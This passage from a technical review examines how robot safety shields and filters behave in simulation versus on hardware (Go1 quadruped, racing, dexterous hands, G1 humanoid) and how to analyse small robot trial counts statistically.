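Their shield, OCR (observation-conditioned reachability), models the robot as a point that moves at the commanded speed and turning rate, plus an unknown disturbance. A neural network takes a scan from the robot's lidar (a laser distance sensor) and predicts the robot's smallest clearance under the best steering and the worst disturbance. When the predicted clearance is 0.49 m or less, the shield replaces the command with the closest one that should keep the clearance from shrinking.

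The 0.49 m margin allows for the network's errors. On simulated test scenes, the network overestimated the clearance by more than this margin in at most 1% of cases. Accepting a 10% rate would have reduced the margin to 0.22 m, and accepting only 0.1% would have raised it to 0.99 m.

The shield estimates the disturbance as the robot walks. It compares the robot's position with where the last two seconds of commands should have taken it, then divides the difference by two seconds. If the robot should have walked 2 m but covered only 1.6 m, the estimated disturbance is 0.2 m/s. The shield collects these estimates over two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets its bound at the mean plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 0.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the bound is 0.3 m/s.

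The bound has no direction, so the shield now allows for the robot being pushed towards an obstacle at 0.3 m/s, even though the robot in this example fell short of its target. Near a wall, the shield accepts only commands that move the robot away at about that speed. A slippery floor therefore makes the shield more restrictive without anyone changing a setting.

### The Go1 in simulation and in a maze

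In simulation, the robot had to cross a field with four randomly placed round obstacles, while carrying unusual payloads and on floors with unusual friction. Each shield ran for 100 trials with ABS-Agile, a learned running policy. ABS is a rival shield that another team designed for this policy.

| Simulated Go1, ABS-Agile policy | Success | Collision | Speed | Shield active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
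| No shield | 75% | 25% | 2.10 m/s | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 20% | 2.03 m/s | 3% |
| OCR | 91% | 9% | 1.22 m/s | 59% |
| OCR without the 0.49 m margin | 81% | 19% | 1.70 m/s | 28% |

OCR prevented more collisions than ABS, but it was active about 20 times as often and the robot moved 40% more slowly. Without its margin, OCR had almost the same collision rate as ABS and was still active nine times as often. Many of those overrides were probably needless, though some may have been very small.

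The speeds and activity rates cover successful runs only, so they leave out any stalls.

On hardware, the robot walked through a maze of walls and round obstacles, ten times per condition. For the slippery condition, Lin and colleagues laid an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle. Their main hardware table gives only successes, collisions and timeouts, so it can't show whether the shield blocked more than in simulation. The speeds and activity rates are in an appendix:

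| Real Go1, ABS-Agile policy | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts | Speed | Shield active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal floor, no shield | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 m/s | 0% |
| Normal floor, ABS | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.59 m/s | 2% |
| Normal floor, OCR | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 m/s | 64% |
| Slippery floor, no shield | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.38 m/s | 0% |
| Slippery floor, ABS | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.49 m/s | 3% |
| Slippery floor, OCR | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 m/s | 60% |

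On the normal floor, the policy succeeded nine times out of ten without a shield, yet OCR was active 64% of the time and cut the robot's speed by 44%. On the slippery floor, where the unshielded robot crashed nine times, OCR was active 60% of the time. OCR was therefore about equally active on both floors, although the robot needed far more help on the slippery one.

ABS also had a steady activity rate, 3% in simulation and 2% to 3% on hardware, but its collisions rose from one to eight when the floor became slippery. An activity rate that stays the same on hardware can mean that the shield isn't responding to a change in the robot's behavior.

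With two other policies, OCR was more active on hardware than in simulation. For one, which combined a planner that avoids obstacles with a learned walking policy, OCR's rate rose from 42% in simulation to 58% on the normal floor and 65% on the slippery one. For the other, which used the same walking policy with a planner that ignores obstacles, the rate rose from 47% to 61% and 68%.

These increases can't be attributed to the hardware alone, because the maze had walls and the simulated field didn't. Payload and friction probably explain little of the difference. When Lin and colleagues varied them in simulation from normal to the most extreme values, OCR's activity changed by at most four percentage points with any of the three policies. They didn't label overrides as needed or needless, so the over-blocking rate is unknown both in simulation and on hardware.

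### How delay and position errors cause stalls

Lin and colleagues explain that delays and errors in the robot's position estimate can look like disturbances. Suppose the robot follows its commands perfectly, but its position estimate jumps by 20 cm because the lidar scan matched the map badly. Divided by two seconds, the jump looks like a disturbance of 0.1 m/s. A late position estimate has a similar effect when the robot speeds up. If the estimate is 0.2 seconds old and the robot has just reached 1 m/s from a standstill, the robot seems to be 20 cm behind where it should be.

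A larger disturbance bound makes the shield treat more of the floor as unsafe. In an open field, the robot takes a wider path around each obstacle. Among closely spaced obstacles, there may be no wider path, and Lin and colleagues report that the robot can then stall.

The estimate also reacts late to real changes. Each estimate covers two seconds of movement, and the shield combines two seconds' worth of estimates, so its bound can depend on movement from up to four seconds ago. When the robot steps onto oil, it may crash before the bound has grown enough. After it leaves the oil, the bound can stay too high for a few seconds and cause needless overrides on a dry floor.

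### Settings changed for narrow corridors

OCR needed two changes before it worked well in very cluttered indoor spaces. Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49 m margin and discarded lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. They believe restricting the readings was necessary because the network had been trained on scenes with a few round obstacles and no walls.

In a corridor less than 0.98 m wide, even a robot in the middle is less than 0.49 m from a wall, so the margin keeps the shield active everywhere if the network's predictions are right. Removing the margin makes such corridors passable, but in the simulated field it also raised collisions from 9% to 19% with ABS-Agile and from 8% to 55% with the planner that ignores obstacles. The narrower cone also excludes obstacles beside and behind the robot.

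Lin and colleagues describe both changes and present the corridor runs as demonstrations, without success rates. If they hadn't mentioned the changes, readers could have concluded that the same shield was used in the ten successful maze runs and the corridor videos.

A study that adjusts its shield between tests should list the settings next to each rate. Otherwise it could report few collisions from a strict setting and fast runs from a loose one, although no single setting gave both. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* reports such a change for its robot hand. Its main tests used a correction weight of 0.5, but tasks such as picking up a rubber duck and standing it upright used a milder setting of 1.5. Even at this setting, the hand stood the duck upright in three of ten trials, compared with seven of ten without the filter. Readers could not have predicted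 this drop from the results at 0.5.

### A second per lap

Borquez and Fisac's simulated racing study shows that loosening a shield that seems too strict in simulation can be a mistake. The nominal policy had learned on tracks with gentle corners, and they tested it on three with sharp ones. At each step, their barrier filter let the car lose at most a set share of its clearance, measured along its best emergency manoeuvre. The cautious version allowed a loss of 8% per step, so a car with 1 m of clearance had to keep at least 92 cm after the next step. The permissive version allowed 55%, which lowered that minimum to 45 cm.

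The filter's model matched the simulator exactly at normal grip. Borquez and Fisac then lowered the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the model. Each row covers 60 laps per grip level:

| Simulated racing | Finished, normal grip | Lap time | Finished, low grip | Crashed, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | 60 | – |
| Cautious filter | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 0 | 31.3 s |
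| Permissive filter | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusting filter | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 0 | 30.8 s |

At low grip, the cautious filter's extra margin prevented ten crashes. The permissive filter also timed out twice, and the laps it finished were slower than those with the cautious filter. At normal grip, the cautious filter added one second per lap and prevented no more crashes than the permissive one, so a designer who tested only in that condition would call the extra margin excessive.

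A margin that looks excessive in simulation may therefore be necessary on hardware. Suppose each crash adds 60 seconds. At low grip, the cautious filter prevents one crash every six laps, which saves ten seconds per lap. At normal grip, it adds one second per lap. Counting only these two effects, the cautious filter saves time overall if more than one lap in 11 is at low grip.

The adjusting filter in the last row becomes more cautious when the policy is in unfamiliar surroundings. It measures unfamiliarity by how badly a second network, trained on the policy's usual lidar scans, reproduces the current scan. The filter gave the best lap times of the three in both conditions. But it can't sense friction, as Borquez and Fisac point out. It worked at low grip because the corners where the car slid also looked unfamiliar. It would stay permissive on an icy straight that looked familiar.

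Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary and haven't tested the filters on a real car. Still, other designers can easily copy the method by measuring a shield's overrides in a simulator that matches the shield's own model, then again with lower friction, weaker brakes or longer delays.

### When the simulator is harsher than the robot

A shield can also be too cautious on hardware because its simulator was too pessimistic. The robot-hand study comes closest to a paired measurement of this. It tested the same policies with the same learned filter, at the same weight of 0.5, in simulation and on a real LEAP hand with 16 joints. The hand had ten seconds to move an object to within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of each goal pose. The simulated figures come from 1,024 runs of 50 goals per object, and the hardware figures from six runs of 50. Each cell gives the rate without the filter, then with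 it:

| Object | Goals reached, simulation | Goals reached, real hand | Drops, simulation | Drops, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 93.8% → 97.2% | 99.0% → 97.3% | 6.5% → 2.4% | 0.7% → 0% |
| Rubber duck | 92.1% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 87.3% | 9.1% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 0.7% |
| Knife | 94.8% → 94.4% | 96.0% → 93.7% | 3.7% → 2.5% | 1.3% → 0.3% |
| Wineglass | 88.6% → 91.3% | 88.7% → 87.7% | 6.1% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 0.3% |

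The filter raised the success rate for two of the four objects in simulation but lowered it for all four on the real hand. The likely reason is that the simulator applied random pushes, varied the friction and dropped some commands, so the hand lost its object more often and the filter could save many goals by preventing drops. On the real hand, the policy rarely dropped anything, so the filter had fewer goals to save but still interfered with the rest.

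For the rubber duck, the study reports that the filter's average correction was 15.3% of the largest possible action in simulation and 15.4% on the real hand. But the filter lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points in simulation and by 9.7 points on hardware. Matching correction sizes therefore don't show that a shield lowers success equally in both places.

The simulation used random wrist orientations and goals from the training set, while the hardware runs used six fixed orientations and new goals. Some of the difference in success may come from these changes.

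In these runs, a motion-capture system tracked the object. With only a wrist camera, the unshielded hand dropped the wineglass in 51 of 300 attempts, and the filter reduced this to 40. The study takes the small reduction as a sign that the camera's view differs too much from the simulated one. But the filter also prevented only about a fifth of wineglass drops in simulation, cutting the rate from 4.4% to 3.5%. The camera may explain why the hand dropped the glass so often, but the filter was already weak in simulation.

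In a test that the simulation didn't include, the policy had to keep a lightbulb spinning near the real hand's fingertips while a robot arm swung the hand around. The hand held on to the bulb in all ten trials with the filter, compared with seven of ten without it. In three of the filtered trials, though, the fingers barely moved. According to the study, the filter's corrections may have been strong enough to stall the policy.

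### States the simulation never reached

On hardware, a shield can also encounter states that never arose in simulation. On the real G1 humanoid, the arm held its position 158 times because the filter had no acceptable command. Liu and colleagues report no such holds in nine simulated runs with their complete filter. They suggest that errors in the estimated switch positions, lag in the arm and variation in the operator's movements led to states near the safety boundary that the simulation never reached. The tasks also differed, since the simulated robot pressed a button with its finger and the real one moved a switch handle with a rigid tool.

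The longest hold, about a minute, began when the tool moved past the edge of the box representing the forbidden switch, where the filter's geometry calculation stopped working. The failure didn't depend on physical effects, since Liu and colleagues reproduced it offline by running the recorded arm positions through the same code. A simulation that moved the tool to the same place could have revealed it.

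Designers can deliberately reproduce some of these problems in simulation. Liu and colleagues gave their simulated filter an outdated map of the control panel. The robot still pressed the button when the panel had moved 30 mm sideways, but it never did when the panel had turned by 5 degrees, though it touched nothing it shouldn't have.

Simulators also produce errors of their own. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a shield for vision-language-action policies, notes that the simulator MuJoCo detects contact using simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible object. The study found that the visible surfaces had actually overlapped in 89% of the recorded collisions without the shield, but in only 41% of those with it. More than half of the shielded robot's collisions may therefore have been artefacts. Widening the shield's margin to eliminate them would protect the robot from shapes that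 don't exist on hardware.

### How to make a matched comparison

Several studies test shields both in simulation and on hardware but emphasize different measurements in each. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a latent safety filter, like those that Mootz and colleagues compared in a maze. The paper's main result in simulation is that interventions were 45% smoother, while its main result on a real Franka arm is that 80% of attempts succeeded safely, compared with 38% for an earlier type of filter that switches abruptly to a fallback. In one pictured attempt, the earlier filter kept the arm from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. Because smoothness and safe success are different measures, comparing these results doesn't show what changed on hardware.

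*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) tests a system that checks a language-driven robot's instructions before it acts, using 230 written tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and experiments on a real robot. The written tasks cover only these checks, so their results can't show how often later checks would stop a physical robot.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) didn't test a shield in *MANIGUARD*, but their study is a good example of a matched design. They ran three vision-language-action policies on a simulated and a real Franka arm, in four matched settings with 30 runs each. They used temporal-logic rules to define violations. In all four settings, the policies ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation and on hardware.

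Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For violations it was 0.09, which is almost no relationship. If simulation can't predict how often a policy does something unsafe on hardware, it probably can't predict how often a shield would need to step in either. The comparison is only approximate, though, because software scored the simulated runs while an operator judged the real ones by eye.

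To adapt this design to shields, researchers would build a physical course, measure it and reproduce it in the simulator. They would keep the trained policy, starting positions, time limit and every shield setting (including margins, sensor range and control rate) the same in both. They would also use the same definition and denominator for the intervention rate, and include stalled and failed runs in every average.

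Adding the robot's measured delay, friction and sensor noise to the simulator can help explain why a shield's override rate differs on hardware. Suppose a shield overrides 10% of steps in an ideal simulation, 22% once these effects are added, and 25% on the robot. The effects would account for 12 of the 15 percentage points. Researchers could also replay the refused actions to check how many of the additional overrides were needless.

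*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* offers a way to separate the effect of the robot's route from that of the shield. It analyses a small network that chooses the robot's actions, and certifies the sensor readings for which those actions obey the safety rules. The shield never overrides the network on certified readings. Which readings are certified depends only on the network, so they are the same in simulation and on hardware. If the robot gets uncertified readings on 5% of its steps in simulation and 15% on hardware, the shield could override the network three times as often on hardware, although neither the shield nor the network has changed.

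Researchers could isolate the effect of the robot's sensors by recording a run with both those sensors and a motion-capture system, then running the shield offline on each set of data. An override that appears only with the data from the robot's own sensors is due to sensing error. A better position estimate could prevent some of these overrides without reducing the margin that protects the robot on a slippery floor.

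## How much can ten or twenty robot trials show?

Even a well-matched hardware comparison usually uses only a few dozen runs, because someone has to reset the scene, watch the robot and be ready to stop it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action policies and found that 10 to 20 trials was most common and that none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

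### Ten out of ten

Suppose a shielded robot finishes all ten of its runs. Its true success rate, the share it would finish over a very large number of similar runs, could still be well below 100%. A robot with a true rate of 90% finishes all ten runs 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 69% does so in about one of every 40 sets of ten runs.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is built on this reasoning. For k successes, the limits L and U of a 95% interval satisfy

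P(k or more successes, if the true rate is L) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is U) = 2.5%

If all n runs succeed, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 69% for ten runs.

| Failures | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2–100% | 83.2–100% |
| One | 55.5–99.7% | 75.1–99.9% |
| Two | 44.4–97.5% | 68.3–98.8% |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the stall rate. No stalls in 10 runs is compatible with a stall rate of up to 31%, and no stalls in 20 runs with a rate of up to 17%. To bring the upper limit below 5%, the robot would need 72 runs without a stall.

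The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few trials. For ten successes in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends exact or Wilson intervals for rates near 0% or 100%. Wilson intervals are a little narrower but, unlike exact intervals, can contain the true rate slightly less than 95% of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists Wilson intervals for every result out of ten, including 72–100% for ten successes and 49–94% for eight.

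*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that two results may still be incompatible when their intervals overlap. On the slippery floor, the Go1 succeeded in eight of ten trials with the OCR shield and one of ten without it. The intervals, 44.4–97.5% and 0.3–44.5%, overlap slightly. But if the shield made no difference, nine successes would be split at least this unevenly only about 0.5% of the time.

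### Why 10,000 steps are not 10,000 observations

Overrides come in long blocks, so the 10,000 control steps that ten short runs can contain provide much less evidence about the intervention rate than their number suggests. The G1 humanoid's longest hold lasted 3,069 cycles, and Liu and colleagues report that the next-longest lasted 361. Once the arm was stuck, each further cycle added almost no information about how often it gets stuck.

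Suppose a robot completes ten runs of 1,000 steps each. The shield overrides 500 steps in each of two runs and none in the other eight, so the intervention rate is 10%. If every step were independent, the 95% interval would be 9.4–10.6%.

Resampling whole runs, a method called the cluster bootstrap, gives a more realistic interval. A computer draws ten runs at random from the ten recorded ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the intervention rate for the drawn set. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

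A set that contains one of the heavily shielded runs three times and the other once has a rate of 20%. About 11% of draws contain neither run and have a rate of 0%. The resulting interval is 0–25%, more than 20 times as wide as the one that treated steps as independent. By this measure, the 10,000 steps determine the rate about as precisely as 22 independent steps would. Logging twice as many steps per second would not change this interval, but it would narrow the interval that treats steps as independent without adding any information.

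The wider interval is only approximate. The true rate can't be zero, because the shield did intervene. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out that four recorded trajectories allow only 256 different resamples, so intervals from so few trajectories are coarse and unreliable. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a project that had counted 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent when they came from only four. The project now reports the number of independent units beside every interval, which would also help readers of shield studies.

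An episode isn't always a large enough unit either. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, treats a whole run as the unit because each job starts from the state the last one left. The G1's 12 rounds covered only two standing positions, with one scene model for each, so they are little evidence of how the filter would behave at a third position.

### Did the shield leave task success unchanged?

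If a study finds no significant drop in task success, the shield may be harmless, or the study may have run too few trials to detect the harm. Suppose a robot succeeds about 62% of the time without the shield. With 20 runs with the shield and 20 without, the success rate would have to drop by about 43 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

To show that a shield does little harm, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the success rates with and without the shield and check whether it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is usually 90%, because the test has to rule out both a large drop and a large rise, each with a 5% risk of error. If only a drop matters, they can run a non-inferiority test, which checks only that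 side. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement and fixing it before seeing the data.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* set an equivalence margin of three percentage points before the experiments. In simulation, the task success rate was 62.93% without the shield and 61.38% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the rates were not close enough to pass the equivalence test either. If the confidence interval was roughly symmetrical around the measured drop of 1.55 points, it included drops of more than three points. The shield may have lowered task success by almost nothing or by more than the margin.

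The result was inconclusive despite 3,744 simulated episodes with each system. Episodes in the same scene resemble each other, so the study averaged the differences within each scene and treated the scenes as its samples, which left only 17. The overall average also hid opposite changes in task success, which fell by 6.9 points when the hazard moved 150 mm away during the episode and rose by 6.7 points when it stood still.

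The drop in the simulated collision rate, from 65.62% to 27.27%, was much larger. An experiment can therefore provide good evidence that a shield prevents collisions but leave it uncertain how much the shield reduces task completion.

The same study also got clear results on task success when it simplified the policy to run faster and left the shield on. With stationary hazards, success was equivalent before and after the change. With hazards that moved 300 mm away, success fell significantly, by 4.17 points.

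The hardware test was far smaller. A physical SO-101 arm attempted four placement tasks, four times each with the shield and four times each without it:

| Physical SO-101 | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the hazard | 3 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Completed the placement | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The study reports these counts without statistical tests, because there were few episodes and a person moved the hazard by hand. If the episodes were independent, a gap this large in contacts would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The placements show very little about whether the success rate changed, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 40 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

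Twenty hardware trials can't establish that success rates with and without a shield are within three points of each other. With separate, independent runs and a success rate near 62%, the interval around the difference would fit within that margin only after about 1,400 runs with the shield and 1,400 without, even if the two measured rates were identical. With 20 of each, it would extend about 25 points in both directions. A small hardware study can still report that interval to show how large a drop in success it couldn't rule out.

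### Pairing the runs

Some starting positions are harder than others, and this variation can hide the effect of a shield. In a paired design, the robot runs from each start once with the shield and once without. Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail don't help to decide which condition is better, so the exact version of McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. If the shield made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either condition.

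Suppose a robot runs from each of 20 marked starts twice, once with the shield and once without. It succeeds both times from seven starts, fails both times from seven, and succeeds only without the shield from six. The success rates are 65% without the shield and 35% with it. If these were 40 unrelated runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. Because the runs are paired, the test uses only the six starts where the outcomes differ, and chance alone would make all six favor the same condition about 3% of the time.

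Six is also the smallest number of disagreeing pairs that can give a p-value below 5%, and the same condition must do better in all six. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) tested two control methods for a robot arm from the same 40 object placements. When the task restricted how the arm could move, one method alone succeeded in 19 pairs and the other alone in one, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the restrictions the split was 11 to 4, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 12% of the time.

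Running all the shielded trials on Monday and the others on Tuesday can make it hard to separate the shield's effect from other changes between the two days. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 physical runs. After someone reorganised the lab, the same policy failed all eight runs from the same kinds of starting conditions. If a shield had been switched on between the two sessions, researchers could easily have blamed it for the failures.

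One recommendation is to alternate the conditions within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* did this with real robot arms. The robot ran every policy once, in random order, from each starting arrangement before the evaluator set up the next. An image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera picture, helped the evaluator put the objects back in place.

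A shield is harder to hide from an evaluator, who may notice it braking. Software can still choose the order of the trials, and written criteria leave the evaluator less room for judgement. The shield has to stay on where a collision could hurt someone or break something. In those cases, researchers can run paired trials of two settings they have already judged safe, such as the normal margin and a wider one.

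Pairing doesn't make small differences easy to find. According to Arkhangelskiy, detecting a five-point difference in success takes 600 to 1,500 pairs.

### Fixing the limits before the first run

Researchers can easily find an effect that isn't there by adding trials until a result becomes significant. If they test after each of five equal batches, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they will report a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. A conventional test therefore needs the number of trials to be set in advance. The time limit, the definition of a stall and the smallest correction that counts as an override should also be set in advance, since changing any of them afterwards can change the result.

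Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues fix the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials, then use their test after each pair of trials to decide whether to stop. Their test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial progress, scored from 0 to 1. Their test keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the total by

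1 + ξ × (progress in condition A − progress in condition B)

The weight ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier pairs. If A is no better than B, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so researchers can stop and declare A better as soon as it does. If ξ were 0.8 throughout and the robot always completed 50 percentage points more of the task in A than in B, the total would pass 20 after nine pairs. On existing robot data, scoring progress through the task instead of only success or failure cut the number of trials needed by up to half.

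Completion times also contain more information than success counts, which helps when a shield mostly slows the robot down. Using a real Franka arm, Arkhangelskiy compared whole distributions of completion times and distinguished two of three closely matched pairs of policies with 25 to 30 runs per object. The method treats a timeout as an unfinished attempt that might have succeeded later. If the robot is standing in front of a box while its policy keeps repeating the same command, a shield study should instead count the timeout as a task the robot would never finish.

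### Keeping the stopped runs

Leaving out runs that an operator stopped can spoil a carefully designed study. Suppose a robot completes ten of 12 runs, and the operator ends the other two because the shield keeps making the arm jerk. Counting both as failures gives an interval of 52–98% for the completion rate. Leaving them out changes the result to ten out of ten, with a lower limit of 69%, and removes the runs in which the shield caused trouble.

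Arkhangelskiy counts safety stops as failures and keeps every episode, including those in which the robot completed nothing. Operators stopped one policy, SmolVLA, in 18.6% of its episodes and two others in 4.2% of theirs, so dropping stopped episodes would have favoured SmolVLA.

Liu and colleagues list all 12 rounds with the G1. The robot operated the target switch in all ten rounds in which the target stayed the same, and failed in both rounds in which the operator changed it. The operator attributed both failures to the arm's limited reach. The list also gives the longest hold in each round, and the hold of just over a minute occurred in one of the ten successful rounds. The arm froze after operating its target and stayed frozen until the operator requested a manual return.
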